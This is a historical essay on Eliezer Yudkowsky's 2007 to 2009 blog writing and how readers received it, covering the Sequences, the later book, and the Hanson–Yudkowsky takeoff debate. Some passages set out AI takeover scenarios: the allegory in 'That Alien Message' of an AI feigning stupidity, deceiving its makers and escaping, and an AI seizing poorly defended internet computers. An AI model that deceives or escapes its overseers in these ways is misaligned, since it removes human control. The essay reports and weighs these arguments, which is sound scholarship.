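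Many readers went back to the earlier posts. One wrote that he had spent all his free time for two weeks reading the archives straight through. nameandnature had read a good part of them by October 2008 and often referred to old posts in comments. Others fell behind, and several were relieved when Yudkowsky told readers in November 2008 that he would soon stop posting daily. One had to set time aside to clear his backlog. A second still had most of the archive to read and was reading more slowly than Yudkowsky was writing. A third, who had read perhaps 60% of the posts and wanted to reread most of them, asked for a table of contents that updated automatically.

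These complaints came from people who liked the blog enough to comment on it, so they are little evidence about anyone who saw the chain of links and left. Even so, they show that the schedule that helped Yudkowsky write also made him harder to read. The essays may depend on each other less than the links suggest. "Guessing the Teacher's Password" retells the puzzle of the plate in a few sentences, and a newcomer can follow it without having read either earlier essay. In 2022 a LessWrong user posted that nobody needed to read the Sequences in order. Yudkowsky himself says on his website that chronological order may help because the material is "heavily interdependent".

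Zahra made his list to summarise every post in one sentence, and got as far as number 27. The volunteers who wrote the LessWrong Wiki's summaries reused many of his sentences and continued from there. In 2011 another group began reposting the essays in their original order, one a day, with a fresh discussion under each. Anyone could take part by posting the next day's essay, according to the notice in *[SEQ RERUN] Guessing the Teacher's Password*. This let latecomers read and discuss the essays much as the first readers had four years earlier, at the same daily pace.

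### From blog posts to a book

Yudkowsky started organising the essays while he was still writing them. "A Human's Guide to Words" ended in March 2008 with a post that listed 37 ways words can go wrong and served as a guide to the series. In June he wrote a guide to the quantum physics posts, followed by four shorter routes through them for readers with different interests. In January 2009 he planned to put the rest of the old posts in order.

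A LessWrong wiki page called "Sequences" brought the series together, with a short description of each and a link to its guide. Yudkowsky designed the page, and in December 2009 he reversed other editors' changes that tidied it but made people click twice to reach an essay. He argued on the page's discussion page, which LessWrong preserves, that each extra click drives some people away and that new users should "see something interesting and attractive as fast as possible".

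The index let readers find the essays, but they still had trouble knowing where to start. It described "Map and Territory" as the place for the most important introductory essays, but also warned that nothing else on the site would make much sense to anyone who had not read "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" and "Reductionism". In January 2011 a user called Document complained that he apparently had to read the introduction before it would make sense, which had bothered him since he arrived. Another user preferred Hay's plain chronological list, which he found more exciting to begin with. Zack Davis, who edited the wiki, thought it should offer people something better than telling them to "go read everything Eliezer's ever written".

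In the post with the graph, Yudkowsky invited readers to sign up for news of a book for general readers, which he thought might take a year or two. Readers kept asking about it. In 2010 or soon after, one who wanted to share the essays with friends and family asked what had happened to the book, since he could not expect them to find their way through linked wiki pages.

The book came out in 2015, almost seven years after the sign-up list, as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, edited it and let buyers choose what to pay. The e-book contains more than three hundred essays, which LessWrong describes as six books in 26 sections: *Map and Territory*, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, *The Machine in the Ghost* (on minds, goals and concepts), *Mere Reality* (on science and the physical world), *Mere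 Goodness* and *Becoming Stronger*. LessWrong says Yudkowsky wrote the original sequences to make a book on rationality, which matches what he told readers in September 2007.

The editors dropped some essays from the old series, added others from the same years that had never belonged to a sequence, and rearranged the rest. They split "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" into several sections, so "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" is now in "Fake Beliefs", while the essays about the plate and the password come later, in "Mysterious Answers". The old index divides the essays on quantum mechanics itself into three groups, one of them on the idea that time is not fundamental, but the book has a single section, "Quantum Physics and Many Worlds". "Fun Theory" and "Ethical Injunctions" no longer have separate sections.

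All this gave newcomers a first page and a fixed order, but it did not make the essays much shorter. Michael (2018) wrote *Rationality*, a condensed version for people who wanted the main ideas, and had to split it into six blog entries because it was too long for one.

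## AI arguments inside essays on evolution, science and ethics, late 2007 to August 2008

While writing a post a day, Yudkowsky was also preparing an argument about AI. From August 2007 to August 2008 he wrote about explanation, natural selection, quantum mechanics and morality. In some of these essays his example of a mistake comes from AI, and one turns unexpectedly to AI at the end. Others hardly mention AI, but he told readers he had needed to write them before he could make a point about it.

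### "Emergence" as an explanation of intelligence

"The Futility of Emergence" follows from the lessons about the metal plate and the teacher's password. Yudkowsky published it on 26 August 2007, according to *[SEQ RERUN] The Futility of Emergence*, four days after the password essay. People call a system's behaviour "emergent" when it arises from many simple parts interacting. Yudkowsky objected that this is true of everything larger than a quark. He had lost count of the times he had heard people call intelligence an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. Learning this doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds. He suggested crossing the word out, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence conveyed any less. He accepted "X emerges from Y" if Y was a detailed model, such as the physics of how atoms interact.

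The essay uses AI only as an example, and elsewhere uses a market crash for the same purpose. No part of its argument depends on what an intelligent machine would do.

Many readers replied that they had never treated "emergent" as an explanation, but used it to rule explanations out. For example, calling a bee colony's order emergent denies the old belief that the queen controls the colony. Another reader imagined a philosopher arguing that a machine made of logic gates cannot understand Chinese because no logic gate does. It is reasonable to answer him that the understanding is emergent, though this does not explain how to build the machine. Yudkowsky challenged his readers to name something that was not emergent, and a centrally planned economy seems to qualify. He was right to criticize the sentence he had kept hearing, but his criticism of the word itself was too sweeping.

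AI researchers have since used "emergence" more narrowly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reviews claims that language models gain some abilities suddenly as developers increase their size and training data. Such a claim would be false if measurements showed gradual improvement, so it has the kind of content Yudkowsky had found missing.

### From natural selection to a machine's goals

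Yudkowsky had meant to publish "Fake Utility Functions" at the start of November 2007. It came out on 6 December, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Fake Utility Functions*. He explained the delay the evening before in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007), listing about thirty posts he had found he needed to write first.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that has one acts to bring about outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought they knew a simple utility function that would make a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people) turn out well. He wanted to show them their mistake with a real case in which experts had misjudged what a simple goal would produce. The best one he knew came from biology, and explaining it required an introduction to evolution that grew into several posts.

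"An Alien God", part of the introduction, points out that foxes look well designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, which would be odd work for a single designer who cared about either. Natural selection has no plan. Genes that leave more copies become more common, even if they cause suffering or will lead to disaster in a thousand generations.

Yudkowsky's "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" is about biologists who wrongly expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so that they would not exhaust their prey. A predator that holds back leaves fewer offspring than neighbours that do not, so restraint normally dies out. The biologist Michael Wade later bred flour beetles in groups and selected the groups with the smallest populations. Even then, the beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae instead of evolving restraint. The earlier biologists had looked for a solution they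 would approve of, but selection favoured whatever kept the numbers down.

These biological claims hold whether or not anyone ever builds an AI, and they support the next step in the argument, which is about people. Selection gave human beings many desires, including a taste for sugar, curiosity and love for their children, rather than a single wish to spread their genes. These desires helped their ancestors reproduce, but people now pursue what they desire for its own sake. A mother, for example, does not derive her love for her daughter from some more basic goal.

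*Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) concludes that no short formula will contain all these desires. Suppose someone proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love, he answers that the machine would encourage it because the relationship between parent and child is complex. Yudkowsky replies that a machine searching for complexity would look for something more complex than families and replace them with it. The proposer already values families and is using complexity to justify them. Yudkowsky compares compressing human morality into a simple function with compressing a large computer file into ten bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 files.

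This is convincing as a description of what people want, but weaker as an account of what they ought to want. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Heading Toward Morality* argued that people's moral intuitions may be more mistaken than Yudkowsky allowed, in which case a single principle might be right even though it conflicts with many of them. The commenter said the philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point under the original essay. The objection matters less for AI than for ethics, since a machine that followed one correct principle could still do things that most people would hate, though anyone who accepts that principle will not see the result as a failure.

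In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", from November 2007, Yudkowsky argues that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines a mindless device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the user adds that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries, and each further correction leaves other terrible outcomes he forgot to exclude. A firefighter doesn't need these corrections because he already shares most of the user's values.

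One reader thought this asked for too much. Someone who wishes for ice cream needs the device to consider what he cares about more than ice cream, such as staying slim, but not what he cares about less. That would shorten the list, though probably not by much if granting the wish could affect people's lives.

The story shows that a short instruction leaves out most of what the speaker wants. It does not show that an AI would carry out the instruction as the device does, because Yudkowsky stipulated that the device had no understanding at all. One reader asked why an AI could not work like a subordinate, who has only a rough idea of what the boss wants but asks when in doubt. Another suggested giving the machine the single goal of interpreting instructions correctly, so that it would study human morality as far as each instruction required. Someone answered that a machine can understand what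 people want without being motivated to do it.

That answer is correct, but it does not refute the suggestion to make correct interpretation the machine's motive. The disagreement is about whether the machine's makers could reliably install that one motive, and whether that motive is much simpler than the morality it replaces. In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky argued that verbal instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe unless it already knew what people wanted.

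The conclusion about AI also depends on how powerful the machine is. A badly worded instruction does little harm if the machine's owners can switch it off when it does something odd. It is dangerous only if the machine can act too fast for them or prevent them from interfering. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) offered a reason to expect trouble even from harmless goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteracted this, since a more capable system achieves more of whatever it is trying to achieve. The evolution essays do not establish this claim about self-improvement, and Yudkowsky did not say that they did. He added a note to "Fake Utility Functions" saying that readers would need much more preparation for Friendly AI as such.

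By August 2008 Yudkowsky had extended the argument to machines that learn from examples instead of instructions. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells a story about a neural network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The weather differed between the photographs with tanks and those without, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might not be true, but the statistical point does not depend on it. Good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later cases come from the same source as the training cases. If they differ even slightly, the network may turn out to have learned something that matched the intended category only in training. He thought that the problem had deep solutions but that nobody could patch it case by case, as he had also said about wishes.

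### The aliens who were slow

In "That Alien Message", which appeared in the middle of his series on quantum physics, Yudkowsky hides the connection with AI until almost the end. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. After about a month and a half, people have recorded 4,194,304 of these signals, which form a picture of 512 by 256 cells. Physicists slowly work out that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, in which some of the objects have moved slightly. Yudkowsky mentions in an aside that computers on this Earth melt whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI, but says this isn't important to the story.

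He then gives what seems to be the moral, that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame.

Later in the story, the senders turn out to be rather stupid aliens who are running the human universe as a simulation on one of their computers. The humans pretend to be stupid too. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' internet and learn the aliens' biology. They then trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials, which lets them build tiny machines in the aliens' world. By then half a billion years have passed for the humans but only three days for the aliens, who suspect nothing. The humans represent an AI and the aliens its makers.

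One reader of "That Alien Message" spent half the story wondering what the point was and was "completely caught off guard" by the ending. Others asked whether the people of Earth stood for the AI. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* dates the story to 22 May 2008 and summarises it as a lesson about evidence, without mentioning AI.

The lesson about evidence rests on a theorem that an observation with two possible results can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty such observations can therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. A reasoner who rules out only a quarter each time needs 49. People usually do far worse than that, so a better reasoner could learn much more from the same evidence.

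The escape depends on assumptions that don't follow from the theorem. If the aliens' day is as long as ours, the humans in the story think about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens. Yudkowsky chose that figure, and the story gives no reason to expect it of an actual AI. The evidence must also be relevant to the question. One reader doubted that anyone could learn about the psychology of whoever made a film of a falling rock by watching it, and Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that we learn nothing about a quantity from an observation uncorrelated with it. The humans in his story learn the aliens' psychology partly by talking to them.

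A reader named Pearson asked for a test in which someone would write a program using the best available methods of inference, show it three frames of a falling ball and see whether it came up with relativity. The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was that any AI able to play this game would kill everyone unless its makers had already solved the problem of Friendliness. That might be a good reason not to build such an AI, but it was not evidence for the claim Pearson had questioned.

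### What the quantum series was for

Yudkowsky began the quantum series on 9 April 2008, according to his guide, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*. Readers soon asked what physics had to do with bias. *[SEQ RERUN] Why Quantum?* dates his answer to 4 June.

The series defends the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The theory's equations describe a particle as spread over many possible positions, but anyone who measures it finds it in one place. On one traditional view, the measurement makes the other possibilities disappear. On the many-worlds view, nothing disappears, and the observer also divides into branches that each see a different result. Both views predict the same measurements in ordinary experiments, but Yudkowsky thought that Bayesian reasoning still required choosing between them. He argued that many-worlds is simpler because it needs no extra law to make possibilities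 disappear. Occam's razor favors simpler theories, and he held that a theory's simplicity depends on its laws, not on how many worlds it implies.

In *Why Quantum?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he gave this conflict between scientific practice and Bayesian reasoning as his first reason for the series. He also wanted to break his readers' trust in scientists. He wrote that many-worlds was a clear and simple problem, and that the problems in AI were about a hundred times less clear-cut. If many physicists could not get many-worlds right without an authority to tell them the answer, someone working on AI would have to reason much better than an average scientist. He added that "you can't just learn a bunch of AI stuff", because the field was so confused that nobody could rely on its traditions, and anyone who wanted to reform it had to know several other sciences.

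He also hoped the series would save intelligent people from wasting more time on the long arguments on transhumanist mailing lists about whether an exact copy of a person would be the same person. He now expected to use at most a tenth of the posts in his planned book. The rest were like letters to himself at fifteen. He wrote that he had found these ideas largely by luck and wanted those who came after him not to have to rely on it. With enough of a start, they might work out "the other 95% on their own" if they studied the relevant sciences.

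This comes closer to a plan for training researchers than anything he had written for the blog nine months earlier, when he explained his daily posting. It is still a hope about unnamed readers, and he does not ask anyone to join the Singularity Institute. He also wrote that if he had started his own blog he might have called it "Reinventing Rationality", but that even this would not have been its real purpose, "which would have been harder to explain", and he did not try to explain it.

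The series is a questionable training exercise because nobody can check the answer. Mitchell Porter, a frequent commenter, argued that many-worlds had no accepted derivation of the rule that gives quantum probabilities, which contain all the theory's predictions. He also thought Yudkowsky had ignored rival theories that do yield those probabilities. A commenter named Stephen disagreed with Porter about the physics, and another reader, who doubted the term "many worlds", thought Yudkowsky had made no major mistake. If many-worlds is wrong, or the evidence does not yet settle the matter, readers who completed the series learned to disagree confidently with experts whose caution was justified.

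Yudkowsky also wanted his detailed case for many-worlds to make readers more willing to trust his other opinions. He told them that he might have equally strong support for those opinions without having months to set it out, and that he might ask for their trust if their lives were at stake. One commenter wondered about "adverse selection". An author will probably defend at length the unusual claims he can defend best, so the ones he asks people to take on trust may be weaker. Asking for trust is also hard to reconcile with his other aim for the series, which was to stop readers trusting authorities.

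### Preparing for ethics

The ethics series is more directly linked to AI. In the comments on "Fake Utility Functions", a reader asked where all the preparation was leading. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that he was gradually giving readers the ability to understand "what the Friendly AI problem is, and why it is hard", and would not spring a grand conclusion on anyone. He explained that most people he discussed the problem with did not grasp the question.

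When Yudkowsky turned to ethics in June 2008, he linked back to that essay from "Heading Toward Morality", which opened the series. GreaterWrong's dated list shows "Optimization and the Singularity" three days later, on 23 June, followed by "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" on the 25th and "No Universally Compelling Arguments" on the 26th. The last two add a premise that was missing from the argument from evolution to wishes. Yudkowsky argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that for any moral argument one could describe a mind that would not accept it. If so, people could not count on a very intelligent machine to discover what is right and do it, because intelligence alone would not make it kind.

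Some readers of the series gave reasons to doubt this. One argued that even alien minds should have some familiar motives, because similar problems produce similar solutions anywhere, just as any creature that needs to build storage cells with the least material will make them hexagonal. Another, Fly, thought that a superintelligence might treat humanity well to show other powerful beings that it was not greedy. Both arguments are worth considering, but Fly's machine would treat humanity well only as long as doing so served its own interests.

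A third reader, Julian Morrison, guessed that Yudkowsky was about to derive morality from mathematics because Friendly AI urgently needed it, and that whole religions would turn out to be provably false. Yudkowsky replied that he had no such plan. His theory of morality would leave ordinary moral judgments, such as the judgment that one should save children from a fire, roughly as they were.

### "Something to Protect" and the charge of concealment

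In *Something to Protect*, published on 30 January 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) described what drives a person to become more rational but did not say what drove him. He wrote that heroes in Western comics acquire powers and then look for a use for them, while in much Japanese fiction the power comes from having someone to protect. He thought rationality worked as power does in the Japanese stories. He argued that people who value rationality for its own sake will stick to their idea of what is rational even when it fails them, while people with something more important at stake will change their methods.

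His example is a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many people prefer the certain option and consider it the rational choice. If your daughter is one of the 500 and you do not know whether she would be among the 400, her chance of survival is 80% with the first option and 90% with the second. Someone who cares more about her than about seeming rational will calculate those odds.

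Yudkowsky wrote that he had improved as a rationalist only once he had "something terribly important" to do. The first commenter asked whether it was AI. A reader, probably manuelg, complained that he couldn't see where Yudkowsky had "skin in the game". Yudkowsky answered that naming the cause in the post would have turned a piece about rationality into "overt propaganda" and spoiled it, and added, "Read my website."

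The word "overt" could mean that the essay was already propaganda and that he preferred readers not to notice. In the same discussion, manuelg suspected that all of the work would eventually serve to attract libertarians and people who wanted to live indefinitely, and to label everyone else irrational. The essay does prepare readers to care about a cause. It advises them not to look for one, but says that if they learn to multiply, they may recognise a "drastically important cause" when they see it. Preventing human extinction is an obvious candidate for anyone who multiplies by the number of people alive.

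This criticism fails if it means that Yudkowsky hid his cause. He replied publicly under the essay and told the reader where to look. The Singularity Institute had published his *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, with a recommendation from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that named the institute. In December 2007 he had told readers that "Fake Utility Functions" was one of many posts relevant to his AI work, with plenty more scheduled. A reader of that post had just seen him on television talking about the Singularity. During 2008 he also discussed his views on the video site Bloggingheads.tv with an interviewer who recalls the conversation in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

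Yudkowsky's web page about his blogging names the institute as his funder, but it uses the institute's 2013 name, so that line was written after the essays. The comments under "Something to Protect" are better evidence of what readers knew in January 2008. Zubon remarked that preventing an unfriendly AI was what Yudkowsky did for a living. Z. M. Davis joked that the lords of a simulated universe were demanding $100 for "SIAI", using the institute's initials without explaining them.

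These were regular readers, however, and someone who followed a link to a single essay would have known less. Such a reader could have accepted that human values are complex, or that people waste most of their evidence, without knowing that Yudkowsky also had a use for the idea in his arguments about AI. That matters most where the essay is one-sided, as it arguably is on many-worlds, because a reader who knows what conclusion an author is working toward can watch for what he leaves out. It matters less for the beetle and mammogram examples, which anyone can check without knowing why Yudkowsky chose them.

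Yudkowsky may have thought that AI would distract people from the lesson, as current politics does. Some readers were already impatient with his digressions. One wrote in December 2007 that he had perhaps enjoyed the blog more when it was just about overcoming bias, and suggested that Yudkowsky should have his own blog. On 31 May 2008 Yudkowsky did publish a post with AI in its title, listed on GreaterWrong as "A Premature Word on AI".

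## AI in the open, the debate with Hanson and the two-month ban, September 2008 to February 2009

In September 2008 Yudkowsky began writing at length about AI, which he had kept in the background. He started with an autobiographical series, "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", about how wrong he had been on the subject.

### A confession and a request for trust

As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. He therefore thought that nobody had to design its goals, and that the best thing a programmer could do for humanity was to build one quickly. He told this story in posts such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he realised in late 2002 that a person could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you." He wrote that he finally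 had to stop and say, "I'm not ready," after he had avoided changing his plans for six years.

In June Yudkowsky had told readers that he might one day ask them to trust opinions he had no time to defend. A writer who admits his mistakes is easier to believe on other subjects, but Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong for years about AI, the subject on which he most wanted to be believed. A commenter named Cormac asked how much these failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. Cormac also found it odd that someone so open about his mistakes still wrote "in the style of someone who's never once before admitted a failure".

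The story also made readers more likely to accept Yudkowsky's new opinion. His main mistake had been to think that AI would be safe by default, so a reader who sympathised with him had already half accepted that it would not be. But a change of mind does not show that the second opinion is better supported than the first. Some readers wanted more than a story. Caledonian asked for a formal definition of "Friendly", or failing that "a quantitative anything". Tim Tyler complained that the blog now had hundreds of posts discussing Friendly AI and that none explained the term.

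The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the plan itself. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group would probably finish second and have no influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a part to be added to a design: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He advised forgetting about rivals to see what the problem required. This advice fits the lesson he had drawn from his own haste, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about timing.

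One commenter found a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he wanted research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence. The commenter concluded that "this blog is his human enhancement project!" Another reader, retired_urologist, replied that he had suggested much the same six weeks earlier and that Yudkowsky had denied it.

### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson opened the debate in November with a business plan. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints 57 blog posts from November and December 2008 along with some later material. Hanson wrote 28 of the posts, Yudkowsky wrote 26, and their guests Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote the other three. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that suddenly improves itself far beyond everyone else.

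On 12 November Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them over many rounds. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main advances to itself. Eventually its costs will be so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

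He then described the closest thing to UberTool he knew of. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the most powerful invention of his century in some detail and had a long head start. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

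Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled in time to see a modern computer. A tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Hanson saw no reason to expect a small team's AI to be an exception.

Hanson did think that a single competitor sometimes wins everything, as when the ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. The gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking between groups. He listed conditions that make a runaway winner more likely, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and others that make one less likely, such as shared standards and firms that need each other's products.

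In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander sums up Hanson's view as a gradual revolution, in which many people invent technologies that others build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Hanson still expected great changes. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, he thought they would most likely come through emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular human brain in software. Many owners could run such copies, so the economy might grow very fast without any one project taking it over.

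### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeover

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was comparing AI with the wrong events. He asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two occasions when something really had taken over the world. His later posts in the debate make clear that he meant the appearance of the first life and of the human brain. He had said when he asked the question that he did not mean farming or industry.

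Yudkowsky argued that organisms and human knowledge had both improved enormously without improving the process behind them. Natural selection produced better organisms but went on working in much the same way, and people have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years with brains of nearly the same design. An AI able to do AI research could redesign the thing that does the research, and its better successor could do so again. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he replied that Engelbart's tools helped his team, but the team still thought with ordinary human brains.

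A calculation that is not from the debate shows why this kind of feedback might matter. Suppose engineers take 18 months to double the speed of computers. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, but physical limits would intervene first.

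Something else probably would change, because the easy improvements come first. If each doubling takes d times as much work as the one before, then:

months for the nth doubling = 18 × (d/2)ⁿ⁻¹

When d is 1, progress explodes as just described. When d is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows. The doublings continue every 18 months only when d is exactly 2. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "Hard Takeoff", published on 2 December. He expected a sharp break around the time AIs became able to do AI theory, and he thought a slow, smooth rise would require many things to go exactly right.

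The word "exactly" makes a slow rise sound less likely than it is. If d is 1.9, progress accelerates, but the first ten doublings take about twelve years, compared with fifteen years when d is 2 and three years when d is 1. A fairly wide range of values of d would give the rest of the world time to react.

Yudkowsky had written in *Hard Takeoff* that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, because real life would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks. One reader asked whether that was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen" and stop ruling out a slow takeoff. The objection seems only partly right. Someone who knows nothing about d can reasonably doubt that it is exactly 2, but he cannot say how likely it is to be near 2.

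Yudkowsky also had to explain why one project would keep its lead. He pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. He also thought AI projects with different values would be less willing to share their discoveries than Engelbart had been to share the mouse.

### Where the two failed to agree

The disagreement was already visible on 16 November in the comments on Hanson's list of conditions. Hanson had used "friendliness" to mean whether one competitor would dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's goals and behaviour, and that an AI more powerful than anyone else could still be Friendly. He told Hanson that this seemed to show "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and changed the sentence.

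Yudkowsky then accepted every item on the list and added several of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the word and did not see why AIs should build on earlier successes any better than human teams with tools.

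They never settled this. Both knew that improvements can feed further improvements, which was the idea behind UberTool, but they disagreed about how much of the work one project could do for itself. In the example of the engineers, if two-thirds of the work in each doubling depends on suppliers and researchers elsewhere who work at their usual pace, the second doubling takes 15 months instead of nine, and no doubling takes less than 12. Hanson thought AI would depend on outsiders in this way, while Yudkowsky thought a mind able to redesign itself would need them much less.

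They also disagreed about what could count as evidence. Hanson wanted to use general ideas about growth and innovation that had already held up in other cases. In "The Weak Inside View" Yudkowsky argued that when the causes behind a trend change, a forecaster should reason about the new causes and accept rough predictions. Hanson's approach is safer if the future resembles the past, but they disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky's can handle something new, though it gave his readers little they could check before the event.

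Both men had written about why honest people disagree, and by December they were writing about their own disagreement. Yudkowsky published "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement" within three days. By Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners with the same priors could not have kept disagreeing as they did. Hanson closed with "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky with "What I Think, If Not Why". They agreed on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and each wrote a post recommending it. They debated AI again in person in 2011.

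### How readers took the debate

Alexander, who had discovered the blog's community only a few months earlier, recalls that thousands of blog readers watched the debate, though he was writing long afterwards and gives no source for the number. Fewer seem to have joined in. On GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky's first six posts in the debate have between 6 and 28 comments each, including any added later. Two technical posts from the week before, about randomness in algorithms, have 96 and 102.

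Later users of LessWrong, who could vote on the old posts, preferred "Is That Your True Rejection?", which is useful outside the debate. It asks whether someone who rejects a claim would change their mind if the reason they gave were removed. The post has 186 points on GreaterWrong, compared with 36 for "Hard Takeoff" and 12 for "Underconstrained Abstractions".

### Counting the posts

After the debate, Yudkowsky turned to Fun Theory, his series about a far better future, which was partly about AI. According to LessWrong's *2009 articles summaries*, he argued that a world with better rules, in which people shape their own futures, may be preferable to one with a deity they can pray to. Anyone designing a superintelligence would have to choose between the two. The summaries also list other purposes for the series, including inspiring people to work for progress and answering religious arguments.

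Counting the posts in the archive shows how much of Yudkowsky's writing was by then about AI and the far future. The count below covers everything he posted from 1 November 2008 to 31 January 2009, Universal Time, including meetup notices and collections of quotations. A post counts as mainly about AI or the far future if LessWrong's *2008 Articles* or *2009 Articles*, which list each post's topics, label it as part of the debate with Hanson or the Fun Theory series. Most of the dates come from GreaterWrong, and most of the others come from riceissa's *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*.

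| Month | All posts | Debate with Hanson | Fun Theory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 34 | 11 | 0 | 32% |
| December 2008 | 34 | 13 | 10 | 68% |
| January 2009 | 32 | 0 | 17 | 53% |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 27 | 51% |

The rule leaves out at least ten posts that clearly belong, including "Logical or Connectionist AI?", "Value is Fragile" and the first three instalments of a story about humans meeting two alien species. Adding those ten brings the share to 61%. The rule also counts Yudkowsky's post on cryonics and several debate posts that are more about disagreement than about AI.

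The change was also quite sudden. Yudkowsky's first post in the debate appeared on 18 November, and 51 of the 80 posts from then to the end of January count under the strict rule. For about ten weeks, a minority of his posts dealt with cognitive biases. But the debate itself, which was mainly about AI, made up only about a quarter of the three months' posts. Much of the rest was about happiness, boredom, stories and what people value.

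### "The Thing That I Protect"

On 7 February 2009 Yudkowsky named the cause he had left out of "Something to Protect" a year earlier. He said he had left it out because anyone can have something to protect, and tying the idea to his own cause would have harmed the post's "integrity".

In "The Thing That I Protect", Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to protect the future, not Friendly AI itself. He said he would be "a strange and dangerous AI wannabe" if the thought of a perfect machine were what kept him going. He was moved to tears by imagining children who grow up without ever knowing a world like ours. He thought the future's weakest point was human value, because only human brains currently contain the pattern of what people care about. If something more powerful arose without that pattern, he argued, nothing would be left to make the future good, and losing even one part of the pattern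 could destroy nearly all of the future's worth.

Yudkowsky thought that building a new AI with the right values, though dangerous, would be safer and easier than altering human brains. Nobody yet knew how to do it, so the work called for careful human reasoning, and he described this as the purpose of his "art". He thus stated clearly at the time that his own rationality served his work on AI, but he did not say in the post that he was teaching rationality to others for the same reason.

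One reader hoped to "build up some awareness" of Friendliness and asked what to show people, saying that newcomers would wander off if given many links. Another asked for a series on Bayesian theory. A third was excited but a little disappointed that the posts on rationality were coming back.

### Two months of silence

Yudkowsky published "...And Say No More Of It" on Sunday 8 February 2009, California time (GreaterWrong dates it to just after midnight on 9 February, Universal Time). He had promised to return to "plain old rationality" the next day. He admitted that for the past few months he had written too much about the Singularity and too little about rationality. He had been saying things he had wanted to say for years, and he apologised to readers who weren't interested. The new site he and Hanson were preparing would begin with a two-month moratorium on Friendly AI and related topics.

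He thought the ban would restore the balance and keep a site meant for a general audience from shrinking into one for special interests. He also thought that some subjects, including this one, make people reason badly even when there is truth in them.

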